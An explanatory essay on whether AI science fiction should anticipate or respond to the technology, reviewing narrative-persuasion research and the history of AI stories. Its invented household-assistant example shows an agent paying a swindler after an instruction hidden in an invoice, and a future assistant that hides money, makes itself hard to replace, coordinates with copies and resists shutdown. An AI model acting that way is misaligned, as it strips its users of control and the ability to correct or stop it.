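# Fiction and the public understanding of AI risk: should science fiction stay ahead of the technology or respond to it?

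## What is the disagreement about?

Science fiction is built on science or technology that does not exist, or does not yet exist in the form shown. Intelligent machines have been one of its subjects since the nineteenth century, and for most of that time no reader had dealt with anything like one. Chatbots changed that in the early 2020s. A novelist or film-maker who begins a story about artificial intelligence (AI) in late 2026 has to choose between depicting machines that do not exist and depicting the ones people already use.

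Amazon's series *Blade Runner 2099* takes the older approach of staying ahead of the technology. In it, replicants, the manufactured people of the earlier films, have taken power and hunt down humans. In *Get a reality check on ‘Blade Runner’ and other AI visions*, Boyle (2026) compares this premise with real cases of users falling in love with chatbots or following a chatbot's advice to tragic ends.

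Audiences do not always distinguish fictional AI from the real technology. In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, the novelist Charlie Jane Anders (2026) complains that when she mentions one of her fictional AIs, people ask how it comments on ChatGPT, which she never had in mind. She worries that any story about a machine with feelings now helps technology companies persuade the public that they are about to build one. The writer Ted Chiang, whom she consulted, suggests that writing fiction about the failings of present systems is one way to avoid this problem. Kirkus Reviews has advised novelists either to set up a story's AI as carefully as they would an invented world or to forget about the real technology altogether.

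### The two positions

Some writers and campaigners favour anticipatory fiction, which depicts AI more capable than any that exists when the author writes. They argue that a society needs time to prepare, and that people do not prepare for what they have never pictured. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," says Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, nuclear weapons and other large threats, in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. Anticipatory fiction is also supposed to reduce groundless fears, since people who have already met a technology in stories will be less shocked by the real thing. *Sci-Fi's Secret Future* (2026), an opinion essay in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, claims that science fiction as a whole gives readers a chance to acclimatise before new machines reach their workplaces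 and intimate lives.

Others want present-focused fiction, meaning fiction about AI systems already in use and their effects on people. They think the important changes are already under way, in how people work, form attachments and make moral choices, and that readers need stories that help them see these changes while they can still do something about them. They think stories about superhuman machines distract readers from these changes. Parra-Orlandoni (2026) thinks decades of watching for the day the machine "wakes up" have kept people occupied with what AI is when they should look at what it does. In her interview with Boyle, the linguist Emily Bender says the cardinal sin of AI portrayals is to make programs seem responsible for what happens, rather than the people who build and run them.

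### What people mean by AI risk

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI, but people who argue about it often have different harms in mind. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, job loss or emotional dependence on chatbots. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) lists systems that recommend criminal sentences, sort job applications and approve credit cards, and chatbots that have sometimes encouraged suicide. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Finn takes both seriously, and he is referring to existential risk when he mentions research that "could sideline humanity entirely".

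Three technical terms recur in the debate. A large language model, the basis of today's chatbots, is a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text one likely piece at a time. Martha Wells, who writes the *Murderbot Diaries* novels, considers such models hardly related to the machine minds of science fiction, according to Scientific American's *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*. An AI agent carries out tasks over many steps using software tools, for example to search, write and run code, or make a payment. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. A system can be misaligned without hating people or being conscious.

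An invented example shows how these ideas turn into different stories. Suppose a family hands its money to a household assistant.

A present-focused version is about trust, shame and liability. The assistant is an AI agent built on a large language model, of a kind a family could set up this year. The mother connects it to the joint account and tells it to cut spending. It cancels the grandmother's dental insurance, which nobody had told it to keep. The father stops opening bank statements. The daughter, who has run up a debt, tells the assistant but not her parents, and the couple start settling quarrels by asking it who is right. Then a swindler hides an instruction in an invoice, the assistant pays him, and the bank points out that the mother authorised the assistant to make payments.

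The anticipatory version takes place decades later. The assistant now invests better than any human, and millions of households use copies of it. The family has told it to keep them secure. It has worked out that the main threat to the family's security is their own interference, so it hides a reserve from them, makes itself hard to replace, and coordinates with the neighbours' copies. When the mother tries to switch it off, she finds that the mortgage, the pension and the bank depend on it.

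Both stories involve misalignment, and the cancelled insurance is a small case of it. They differ in how much the system can do with its mistaken aim and in how far a reader can check the author. Anyone who has used a chatbot can judge whether the first assistant is believable, but readers have to take the second one's behaviour on the author's word. An author who gets it wrong will mislead people about a danger they have no other way to picture. The anticipatory story has the advantage that people can read it before what it describes is possible.

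Whether a story anticipates the technology or responds to it depends on when it was written. A thriller about AI agents that break into another company's computers would have been anticipatory a few years ago, but OpenAI's agents did that to Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What "ahead" can mean

A story can be ahead of its time because the author foresaw a device. The flip phone is the standard example. In a set of interviews with science-fiction writers in Nautilus, the novelist Cory Doctorow repeats that its designers took inspiration from the props on *Star Trek*. But fiction's record of foreseeing AI is poor. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, Chiang says that even people working in the field had not anticipated generative AI, which produces text and images.

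Predicting a device and predicting what it will do to people are separate skills. N.K. Jemisin, another of the novelists in Nautilus, acknowledges that many old books predicted particular technologies correctly, but says their writers missed "how we'd apply them, how we'd break them, how they'd break us." She thinks writers who understood society were better forecasters, and names Octavia Butler, who in her view foresaw the present direction of American politics thirty years ago.

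Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, tried to quantify the difference by scoring well-known stories separately on how people built the AI, what it could do, and how it reached the public. Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), about people who raise digital creatures for a company that then fails, came first overall. It scored 8.5 out of 10 for how the AI is sold, used and paid for, but only 4.7 for what the AI can do. The scores are one reader's judgement on a personal website, so the decimals mean little. Still, the gap illustrates how a writer can misjudge what AI can do and describe the business around it accurately. Chiang's creatures take years to grow up and do no scientific research, but his account of what it costs to keep them running after the company collapses is close to the real business.

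"Ahead" can also describe fiction that proposes a future to aim at. Such fiction doesn't need to be accurate, because its author hopes to influence what gets built. The Future of Life Institute runs a competition in which teams invent worlds with friendly AI. Scientific American describes one entry in which a central AI distributes goods fairly and another in which artificial governance programs argue for peace. Charles Stross, writing in Nautilus, sees a problem with using fiction as a plan. Once he excludes everything that breaks the laws of physics, the remaining fiction is more often a "horrible cautionary warning" than a place anyone should want to reach.

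Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these meanings of "staying ahead". Novelists failed to predict large language models, which is evidence that fiction is poor at forecasting devices. That failure doesn't show whether fiction can prepare people for the consequences of technology, or whether hopeful stories are worth writing.

### Warning, calming and explaining

People also disagree about what purpose fiction should serve. The oldest purpose is to warn. The novelist David Brin tells Nautilus that retired military officers credit films such as *Fail-Safe* and *War Games* with changes that helped prevent accidental war. This is secondhand testimony about events that did not occur, so it would be hard to confirm. Audiences also may not recognize a warning as one. *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (World Literature Today, 2023) argues that stories of AI destroying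 humanity promote a thrilling future far more than they caution against it.

People who think the public fears the wrong thing about AI want fiction to calm that fear. Javorsky recalls that when her institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work included a picture of the Terminator, although real systems have no malevolence. Her institute exists partly to raise the alarm, and her complaint fits that purpose if fearing the wrong thing keeps people from fearing the right one. Someone who expects a hateful robot may not recognise a useful assistant with a badly specified goal as a danger.

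Explaining means giving people a feel for how a system behaves and what is at stake. Utah Public Radio's *UnDisciplined* (2026) says one of science fiction's main roles is to make unfamiliar ideas "emotionally legible". *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) makes the more political claim that fiction can bring people with other kinds of expertise and experience into debates about AI.

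The tasks conflict. Fear makes a warning more effective but defeats an attempt to calm readers, and an exact explanation of how a credit model works may neither frighten nor reassure them. The tasks also don't correspond to the two positions. The story of the family and the swindler is a warning about the present, while Javorsky's friendly futures are anticipatory fiction meant partly to calm.

### The machine that turns on its makers

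Nearly everyone in this debate is responding to a plot inherited from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which a scientist makes a living creature that destroys him. Samuel Butler applied the idea to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, which he signed "Cellarius". He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people were daily giving them more self-regulating power, which would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He concluded that human beings were making their own successors and would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man."

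In Butler's letter, machines gain control through human dependence rather than revolt, as more people spend their lives tending equipment. He expects the machines to treat people kindly, since they will need humans to feed and repair them and to help them reproduce. He closes by demanding that every machine be destroyed, and adds that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun. Infobae's *Cómo la ciencia ficción anticipó la inteligencia artificial* (2026) recounts how a people in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) destroys its machines and keeps the remains in museums as a reminder.

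The robot uprising came with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. According to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Czech word ROBOT celebrates its 100th anniversary this year* (2021), the play appeared in print in November 1920, and an amateur company first performed it on 2 January 1921, three weeks before the National Theatre in Prague. Čapek's robots are made of living tissue and mass-produced for work. In the second act, they issue an order to kill all mankind, spare the factories and railways, and then return to work.

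By then births have stopped, and the universities have petitioned for limits on robot production. The shareholders refuse, governments want robots for their armies, and manufacturers keep ordering more. When the company's managers learn of the revolt, they plan new factories that will make robots of different nationalities, so that the robots will hate each other. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* quotes Čapek telling a London paper, "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." Jordan reads the play as a critique of mechanisation and of the efficiency movement of Čapek's own day, which makes it as much about 1920 as about the future.

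Isaac Asimov wrote his robot stories partly in reaction to the stock figure of the menacing robot. He published them in cheap magazines and collected them as *I, Robot* in 1950. His robots obey built-in laws, and the plots come from the unexpected ways those laws work out. Later films made machines a threat again. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet has started a nuclear war against humanity and sends a robot assassin back in time.

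In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with the voice of his operating system, which seems to love him back, then outgrows him and leaves. The film has no violence, and of all these works it is the closest to how people use AI now. Finn notes with some dismay that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, referred to it when he introduced a new model of ChatGPT.

These works contain different warnings. Butler was concerned with dependence, Čapek with commerce and war, and Jonze with attachment. Skynet is only the example most people remember, and arguments against "the *Terminator* story" often miss the rest of the tradition. Butler and Čapek make it hard to argue that writers must choose between staying ahead of technology and responding to it, because each used an imagined future to describe what machines were doing to people in his own time.

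### Writers who refuse the question

Andy Weir, the author of *The Martian*, thinks fiction has no such duty. "I write solely to entertain and for no other purpose," he tells Nautilus. Morals and agendas annoy him as a reader because they break his absorption in a story, and he believes writers who forget they are entertainers do worse work. He says science fiction can't sway the direction of society, though he would be glad to inspire a few future scientists. Chiang, whose politics are very different, also rejected a public mission for the genre when TIME suggested one. He said he did not want it to have any priority above being good art.

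Jemisin objects on moral grounds to the idea that fiction makes people do things. She finds it infantilising, and suspects that billionaires who cite novels as their inspiration are shifting responsibility for their own choices onto the books.

Weir is not entirely consistent. In the same interview he complains that "dark, dismal technophobia" has taken over science fiction, and names the television series *Black Mirror*. He may only mean that such stories are tedious and untrue. But if stories have no influence on society, their gloom does little harm outside the theatre. His refusal is strongest as a claim about what writers owe the public. It is hard to dispute there, because nobody can oblige a novelist to serve a campaign, and a novel written to order is likely to be bad. It is much weaker as a claim about how fiction affects its audience. A film made purely for fun can still give millions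 of people their picture of AI, as Javorsky found with the Terminator.

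## How can a story change what people think about a danger?

Andy Weir's claim that fiction can't sway society can be tested. For several decades, psychologists and communication researchers have studied narrative persuasion, the change in beliefs, attitudes or intentions that comes from following a story. Most of the stories they study are about illness, crime or prejudice. The researchers broadly agree that stories have some effect but disagree about how. A writer who wants to warn or calm people about AI would make different choices depending on which explanation is right.

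### Absorption

The best-known explanation is transportation, or absorption in a story that engages attention, feeling and imagery. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) predicted that the more absorbed readers are, the closer their real-world beliefs will be to those the story implies. They measured absorption with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." Their main test story was a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a small girl to death in a shopping mall.

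In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed half thought such violence more likely than the other half did. They were also more inclined to restrict the freedom of psychiatric patients, though that difference fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. In the second experiment, students circled any passage that seemed false. The more absorbed readers circled about four passages on average, and the others more than ten. Students who thought the story was fiction were as absorbed as those who took it for a newspaper report, and they held much the same beliefs afterwards.

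Sherwin Nuland wrote the original account to explain how the body dies. He was not arguing about malls or psychiatric patients, yet readers' beliefs about those subjects were associated with how absorbed they were in the story. A writer evidently has limited control over which beliefs readers take away. A novelist who wants to warn about AI with badly specified goals could leave readers afraid of robots.

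It is hard to tell whether absorption itself changes beliefs, because readers decide for themselves how absorbed to become, and absorbed readers may differ from the rest in other ways. Green and Brock tried to control absorption with instructions, for example by telling some students to hunt for words too hard for a fourth-grade pupil. Several students said they got caught up in the story and forgot the task. The instructions had no reliable effect in two experiments. In a later experiment with 258 participants, instructions did reduce absorption, and beliefs that matched the story were weaker too.

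Absorption also seems to explain only a little of stories' persuasive effect. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies that compared a story with a non-narrative message. Absorption accounted for less than a tenth of the stories' advantage immediately afterwards, and for no detectable part of it later. Fewer than half of the studies measured absorption, so this estimate is rough.

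A reader's own experience can also interrupt absorption in a story. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, note that memories that agree with a story reinforce its message, while memories that contradict it are likely to make the reader critical. Anyone who has used a chatbot can compare a story about one with their own memories, but nobody has experience of superhuman machines to compare with a story about them.

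### Characters and counter-arguments

Readers who identify with a character lose some awareness of themselves and take on that character's feelings, goals and point of view. If identification drives persuasion, readers should move towards the opinions of whichever character they identify with. Green and Appel cite several studies in which identification helped to change attitudes.

A writer can't be sure which character a reader will identify with. In the story of the family and its household assistant, a reader who identifies with the mother will probably distrust the assistant, while one who identifies with the daughter may be grateful that she had something to confide in. Some dangers also lack a natural protagonist. A biased credit model that slightly disadvantages a million applicants is hard to experience through any one of them, unless the author makes that person's case unusually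 dramatic.

Stories may also change minds because they meet less resistance. People tend to think up objections when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Someone following a plot has less attention for objections and less wish to spoil the pleasure by raising them. The students who circled so few false passages fit this explanation. If it is right, stories should persuade better than plain argument, especially among people who disagree, and an obvious message should make the audience more resistant again.

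There is little evidence for that last prediction. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, compared dramas that educators designed to change minds with films and programmes made mainly to entertain, and found almost identical average effects. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers usually test educational dramas in ordinary settings and commercial ones in laboratories, and the two kinds usually cover different topics. There is no sign in these experiments that an agenda makes a drama less persuasive, though Weir may be right that it makes a novel worse.

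### Vivid cases, heavy viewing and borrowed experience

A vivid example can make an event seem more likely than the statistics warrant. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, describe a study in which Gibson and Zillmann gave people either true figures about what happens to car-jacking victims or descriptions of particular incidents. The descriptions distorted people's picture of the crime more after a week than at first.

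On this account, people who watch machines destroy a city in a film are likely to overestimate the chance of it happening and underestimate harms that build up without a memorable scene. But it is hard to judge whether a shift in someone's estimate is an error. Criminologists can check a viewer's estimate of car-jackings against the actual total, but nobody has such a count for AI catastrophes, so a film that raises a viewer's estimate may be correcting complacency or creating a false fear.

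Cultivation is a slower process in which repeated exposure to the same kinds of media content shapes people's beliefs. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed the idea to explain the effects of television. They expected heavy viewers to come to see the world as television shows it, whatever any single programme contains. They also expected heavy viewers from different backgrounds to grow more alike in their opinions, which they called mainstreaming. Many studies have linked watching violent television with fear of becoming a victim.

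Gerbner's theory is hard to apply to science because portrayals of science are mixed. *Fictional scenarios, real concerns* (Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of more than 200 science-fiction films in which 60% showed science as dangerous and 35% showed it going out of control. It also cites a study of television in which 80% of scientists were good characters and only 3% were bad. Such a mix could produce hope, worry or both, and researchers have found each of these, as well as no association at all. The theory is hard to refute because it can fit all of these results. Gerbner also worked when most households watched the same few channels, and streaming has since split the audience.

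The political scientists Daniel and Musgrave propose that fiction gives people "synthetic experiences" that slightly change how they think about the world. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young summarise the theory on the political science site Good Authority. If invented events can stand in for lived ones, they should matter most where people have little real experience, as with advanced AI. But the theory assumes that people use a story as evidence even though they know it is invented. Carpenter and Young thought the claim that popular culture makes political action possible had hardly been tested, and in their own experiment on autonomous weapons they found a link with science fiction only among its heaviest viewers.

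### How large the effects are

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, found that people who had encountered a story were more likely to agree with it on every outcome they examined. They reported the effect size, or strength of the association, as a correlation (r), where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Rahmani and colleagues reported theirs as d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread. The table converts the older correlations to d so that readers can compare the two.

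| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard: r | Studies | People | Converted to d | Rahmani and colleagues: d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 37 | 7,376 | 0.35 | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 40 | 7,132 | 0.39 | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 28 | 5,211 | 0.35 | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) |
| Behaviours | 0.23 | 5 | 978 | 0.47 | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) |

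If equal numbers of people did and did not encounter the story, and each group's scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.17 means that the person who encountered the story would hold the more story-like belief in about 60 of 100 random pairs. With no effect, it would be 50. The correlation converts to an effect size of d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / 0.985, or about 0.35. The chance that the person who encountered the story scores higher is the share of a standard bell curve below d / √2. Here d / √2 is about 0.24, which gives a share of about 60%.

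That is a modest shift, and the effect is probably smaller outside the laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in laboratory experiments but only 0.11 in field experiments, where people encountered the drama in conditions closer to ordinary life. With an effect of 0.11, the person who encountered the drama would score higher in about 53 pairs in 100, and the field estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The field figure is the better guide for a film-maker who hopes to influence a country.

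It is also unclear whether stories work better than plain information. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 experiments comparing a story with a non-narrative message that had equivalent content. The stories did better by 0.23 on average, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60. For beliefs alone, the difference was almost zero, and Oschatz and Marker also found that stories had no reliable advantage in changing beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, a meta-analysis of health messages, links statistical evidence to changes in beliefs and attitudes, and narrative evidence to changes in intentions. There is therefore little reason to write a novel if the only goal is to teach the public how a language model works.

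Stories may still reach more people than other messages do, an advantage these experiments can't detect. People seek out films far more often than leaflets, and participants in several of the experiments enjoyed the stories more than the equivalent information. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main strength of stories is the size and variety of the audience they attract. None of the experiments they reviewed tested this by comparing stories with non-narrative messages while letting people choose whether to watch.

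These figures are an especially uncertain guide to the effect of novels. Rahmani and colleagues included only film, television, radio and podcasts. In *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (2015), Shen, Sheer and Li combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of just 0.063. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. Oschatz and Marker, however, found that printed stories had at least as large an advantage over non-narrative messages as filmed ones did. It is still unclear whether print persuades less than film, and few of these experiments used anything as long as a novel.

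There is also very little evidence on whether stories change which problems people consider important, though campaigners who want fiction to move AI up the public agenda are relying on this effect. Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies that measured it, and the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Whether the effects last

An ordinary persuasive message usually loses its effect over time. Appel and Richter tested whether the effect of fiction can grow instead. They took a story about a student whose kidnapping turns out to be a hoax and inserted 16 factual claims into the conversations. Half of the claims were false, including one that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Fifty-eight people in Cologne read a version of the story, and 23 read an unrelated one. Half of the participants rated the claims immediately and the other half two weeks later.

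Readers who had read a false claim in fiction agreed less with the truth than the comparison group did. The gap was 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately after reading and 0.61 points two weeks later. Psychologists call this delayed increase a sleeper effect. Appel and Richter suggest, but did not test, that readers at first discount a claim because it came from fiction, then forget the source and remember the claim. The sample was small, and the claims concerned incidental facts about which few readers would have held strong opinions. A passing line about how chatbots work might influence viewers in the same way. Their opinions on whether governments should restrict AI are a different kind of belief, which news and conversation continue to influence.

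Larger reviews give less reason to expect a story's influence to grow over time. The studies that Oschatz and Marker pooled followed up with participants between one day and six months later. Stories kept their small advantage over non-narrative messages, at 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 later, though both kinds of message could have lost influence at a similar rate. For fictional stories, the later advantage was 0.08 and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. All but two of the studies concerned health.

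Rahmani and colleagues found average effects of 0.27 in immediate tests and 0.20 in later ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the two averages came from different studies. In almost every study that measured the same drama both early and late, the effect declined. The sleeper effect therefore looks like an exception. The effect usually fades partially, and some of it is occasionally detectable more than a year later.

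### What each kind of study can show

Suppose that viewers of *Orphan Black*, a television series about women who discover that they are clones, worry more about genetic engineering than other people do. A one-time survey could detect that difference but not explain it. The series may have worried them, or they may have chosen it because the subject already worried them. An interest in biology might also lead people both to watch the series and to worry.

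People who choose science fiction probably already differ from other people. They may be more curious about technology, know more about it, or enjoy imagining disasters. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age, education and knowledge of genetics, but not for the ones they haven't.

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once. If worry rises only among those who watched the series between two interviews, it is harder to argue that their earlier worry explains the difference. But they may have become more worried because they also read more news about genetics in those months, or because friends persuaded them both to watch and to worry.

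A randomised experiment deals with this by choosing at random who sees the story. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them is good evidence that the story caused it. Experiments are less realistic than ordinary viewing, though, because participants watch what the researcher gives them, often in one sitting, and usually answer questions straight afterwards. Nobody can randomly assign a person to twenty years of television, so research on cultivation depends heavily on surveys.

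Even an experiment randomizes only what the researcher assigns. Green and Brock could randomly assign the label on a story, but when they compared absorbed readers with less absorbed ones, they faced the same problem as a survey researcher, because the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their beliefs.

### Warnings about nuclear war, climate and genome editing

About 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the Kansas City area, when the American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. William Adams and colleagues polled Americans shortly before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions on nuclear arms policy. Many viewers already feared nuclear war, so they may have learned little from the film. A warning about a less familiar danger might change opinions more.

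In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), climate change causes a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after its release and found that people who had seen it were more worried about climate change, and more willing to act on it, than people who had not. Climate change can't happen that fast, so a film does not seem to need scientific accuracy to be associated with greater concern. But viewers had chosen to see the film, so some of the difference probably existed beforehand.

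In an experiment published in 2020, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to read either a short story about climate change or an unrelated one. The climate stories had small positive effects on several beliefs and attitudes immediately afterwards, but the effects were no longer statistically significant a month later. This experiment provides the best evidence of cause among the climate and nuclear studies here, and it gives little reason to expect a lasting effect from a single story.

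Genome editing is closer to AI in one respect, because most people had heard of it in fiction before it was practical. Eichmeier and colleagues used a representative survey of 1,600 American adults from December 2016 and January 2017. Respondents rated how much attention they paid to science-fiction films and television, and how likely they considered various benefits and risks of editing human genes. People who paid more attention to science fiction rated both the benefits and the risks as more likely. They were no more or less concerned overall, as measured by questions such as whether the technology "messes with nature".

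The survey also gave some support to mainstreaming. Among people who paid little attention to science fiction, conservatives were more concerned than liberals. The two groups were closer together among people who paid a lot of attention to it, where conservatives were less concerned than conservatives who paid little, and liberals were more concerned than liberals who paid little. The survey did not find the same convergence between religious and less religious people, or between those who defer to scientists and those who don't.

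Eichmeier and colleagues warn that a survey at one point in time can't establish cause. They also asked about science fiction in general, so a respondent who watched only space adventures counted the same as one who watched films about cloning. Van Witsen drops the caution about cause in *The Power of Once Upon A Time*, a summary for general readers, and writes that science fiction "made liberals more concerned" about the risks. He also reports that science fiction's followers saw gene editing as less of a risk, although they rated the risks higher in the survey.

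## What do stories about AI show, and what do people remember from them?

Scholars of AI fiction have looked more closely than the genome-editing survey did at what the stories contain. Much of the later discussion goes back to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. It summarises four workshops that brought together more than 150 researchers, journalists, officials and artists, and it focuses mainly on the English-speaking West. Its claims about which themes are prevalent are based on the opinion of well-read people rather than a systematic count of stories.

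### Bodies, extremes and control

Fictional AI usually has a body, most often a human one. People take themselves as the model of intelligence and imagine machines doing human jobs, and films need characters that actors can play. The habit is at least as old as the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has golden attendants who look like young women and can think and speak. Giving AI a human body also brings in stereotypes. In *Ex Machina* (2014), the man who judges whether the robot Ava has humanlike intelligence has no expertise and was chosen because he would find her attractive.

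Exceptions include E.M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which humanity depends on and worships a single vast system until it breaks down, and Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which benevolent artificial Minds govern a society.

The stories also tend towards extremes, in which AI either abolishes disease and work or enslaves everyone. The workshops attributed this partly to the demands of storytelling, because conflict holds an audience and a perfect world is dull. Money is another reason, since studios approve films that resemble earlier successes. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* finds that fear of AI persists in films throughout the period, although friendlier machines such as the rubbish-collecting robot in *WALL-E* (2008) have become more common in recent decades.

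A workshop speaker analysed a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring theme in films about AI. Members of the public had raised the same concern when the Royal Society brought them together with scientists to discuss machine learning.

The report mainly criticises the gap between the stories and the technology. Fiction concentrates on a small part of AI research, or on machines that may be decades or centuries away, while biased decisions and loss of privacy are harder to turn into compelling plots. The report dates from 2018, and fluent conversation with a machine has since become real. *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence* (Hudson, Finn and Wylie, 2023) tries to look beyond killer robots by analysing almost 100 recent works and interviewing technologists and writers about the near future.

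### Four hopes and the fears that come with them

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who both worked on the Royal Society project, examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. *Scary Robots* (2019), by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, explains the pairs and then tests them on the British public.

The hope of immortality is that AI will transform medicine so thoroughly that people no longer have to die. The matching fear is inhumanity, since someone who extends their life this way may stop being the same person, or a person at all. In *Transcendence* (2014), a woman helps upload her dying husband's mind to a computer, and his friends come to doubt that the result is him.

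In stories about AI, machines that free people from drudgery can also make them obsolete. In *WALL-E*, machines do everything for the passengers on a spaceship, who can barely stand.

Gratification means having an artificial companion who meets every desire. It carries the risk of alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to each other. In E.T.A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), the hero neglects his fiancée for Olimpia, a beautiful and attentive listener, and loses his mind when he discovers that she is an automaton.

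Dominance means power over others, and it comes with the fear of an uprising. In Greek legend, the bronze giant Talos protected Crete by throwing stones at invaders. Skynet in *The Terminator* attacks the people it was supposed to defend.

Cave and Dihal argue that the conditions needed to fulfil each hope also make the corresponding fear possible. On this view, a cheerful story and a grim one may share a premise and differ only in who keeps control. None of their eight categories of hopes and fears describes a machine that is simply unfair or mistaken, such as a biased credit model.

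### Missing stories

In the summer of 2020, researchers asked 25 scholars of AI and related subjects which stories they thought the public was missing. Most thought the familiar stories presented AI as either a threat or a miracle cure. They wanted fiction about its ordinary uses and small benefits in factories, farms and postal depots, and about who gains and who loses. One scholar with very poor eyesight longed for a self-driving car, but the scholar's partner hated the idea. Over half of the scholars mentioned AI as an aid to art and music.

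These interviews record what experts believe about stories, and the experts may have overlooked some works. The Royal Society lists unusual ones, such as *Conceiving Ada* (1997), a film with a female AI researcher whose creations take the form of a dog and a bird, but complains that few people see them. If so, writing more such stories will not help much unless studios and publishers also promote them.

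The story of the family and the swindler has plenty of conflict, even though it involves only ordinary things such as a joint bank account. Several of the scholars admitted that everyday stories might be boring, but that seems too pessimistic.

### Is Japanese fiction different?

Writers often contrast the Terminator with Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat who befriends a Japanese schoolboy. The Royal Society adds Astro Boy, the friendly hero of a comic that began in 1952, and Tetsujin-28, a giant robot operated by remote control that has no will of its own. The Society suggests that Japanese fiction more often presents AI as a friend or tool, and less often as a servant or slave.

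The 2018 report offers only these examples as evidence. It lists comparison between cultures as a subject for future research, but in the accompanying press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society treats the contrast as established and asks what explains it. Cave and colleagues then cite the report for the claim that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend, but the report describes fictional characters and does not measure opinion. A few famous characters are not enough to establish a cultural difference, because the West has lovable robots too, including C-3PO in *Star Wars*.

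Some better evidence supports a regional difference. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) cites cross-national research that found Western influence on AI fiction all over the world, with distinct local features mainly in certain Asian countries. This makes it plausible that Japanese AI fiction differs, but it does not show that friendly robots in comics made anyone less afraid of AI.

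### Robots as metaphors

Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, objects to criticism of unrealistic AI because science fiction is drama for a human audience, not forecasting or technology assessment. Writers make machines humanlike or independent because the drama requires it, and a fictional AI is often a metaphor for people, labour or power rather than a depiction of AI. Čapek's robots stand for forced labourers, as their name suggests, so whether anyone could manufacture them is irrelevant to the point of the play.

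The Royal Society itself reads some stories this way, suggesting that the fear of domination by a superior machine may reflect a history in which colonisers justified their rule by claiming superior intelligence. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) also attacks literal readings. She reads *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), the story of a robot boy who wants to be real, as a film about a corporation that keeps selling a fairy tale while rising seas flood cities.

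Hermann is persuasive about how critics should judge a story, but viewers can still take it literally. A viewer can miss the metaphor in *The Terminator* and still remember the metal skeleton. Hermann's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* cites a 2019 survey by the German Informatics Society in which 76% of respondents knew the Terminator's name, more than knew any other fictional AI. Her defence is also less useful to campaigners, because anyone who offers a story as a warning about real machines is asking the audience to take its machines literally, and then accuracy matters.

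### What people pictured before ChatGPT

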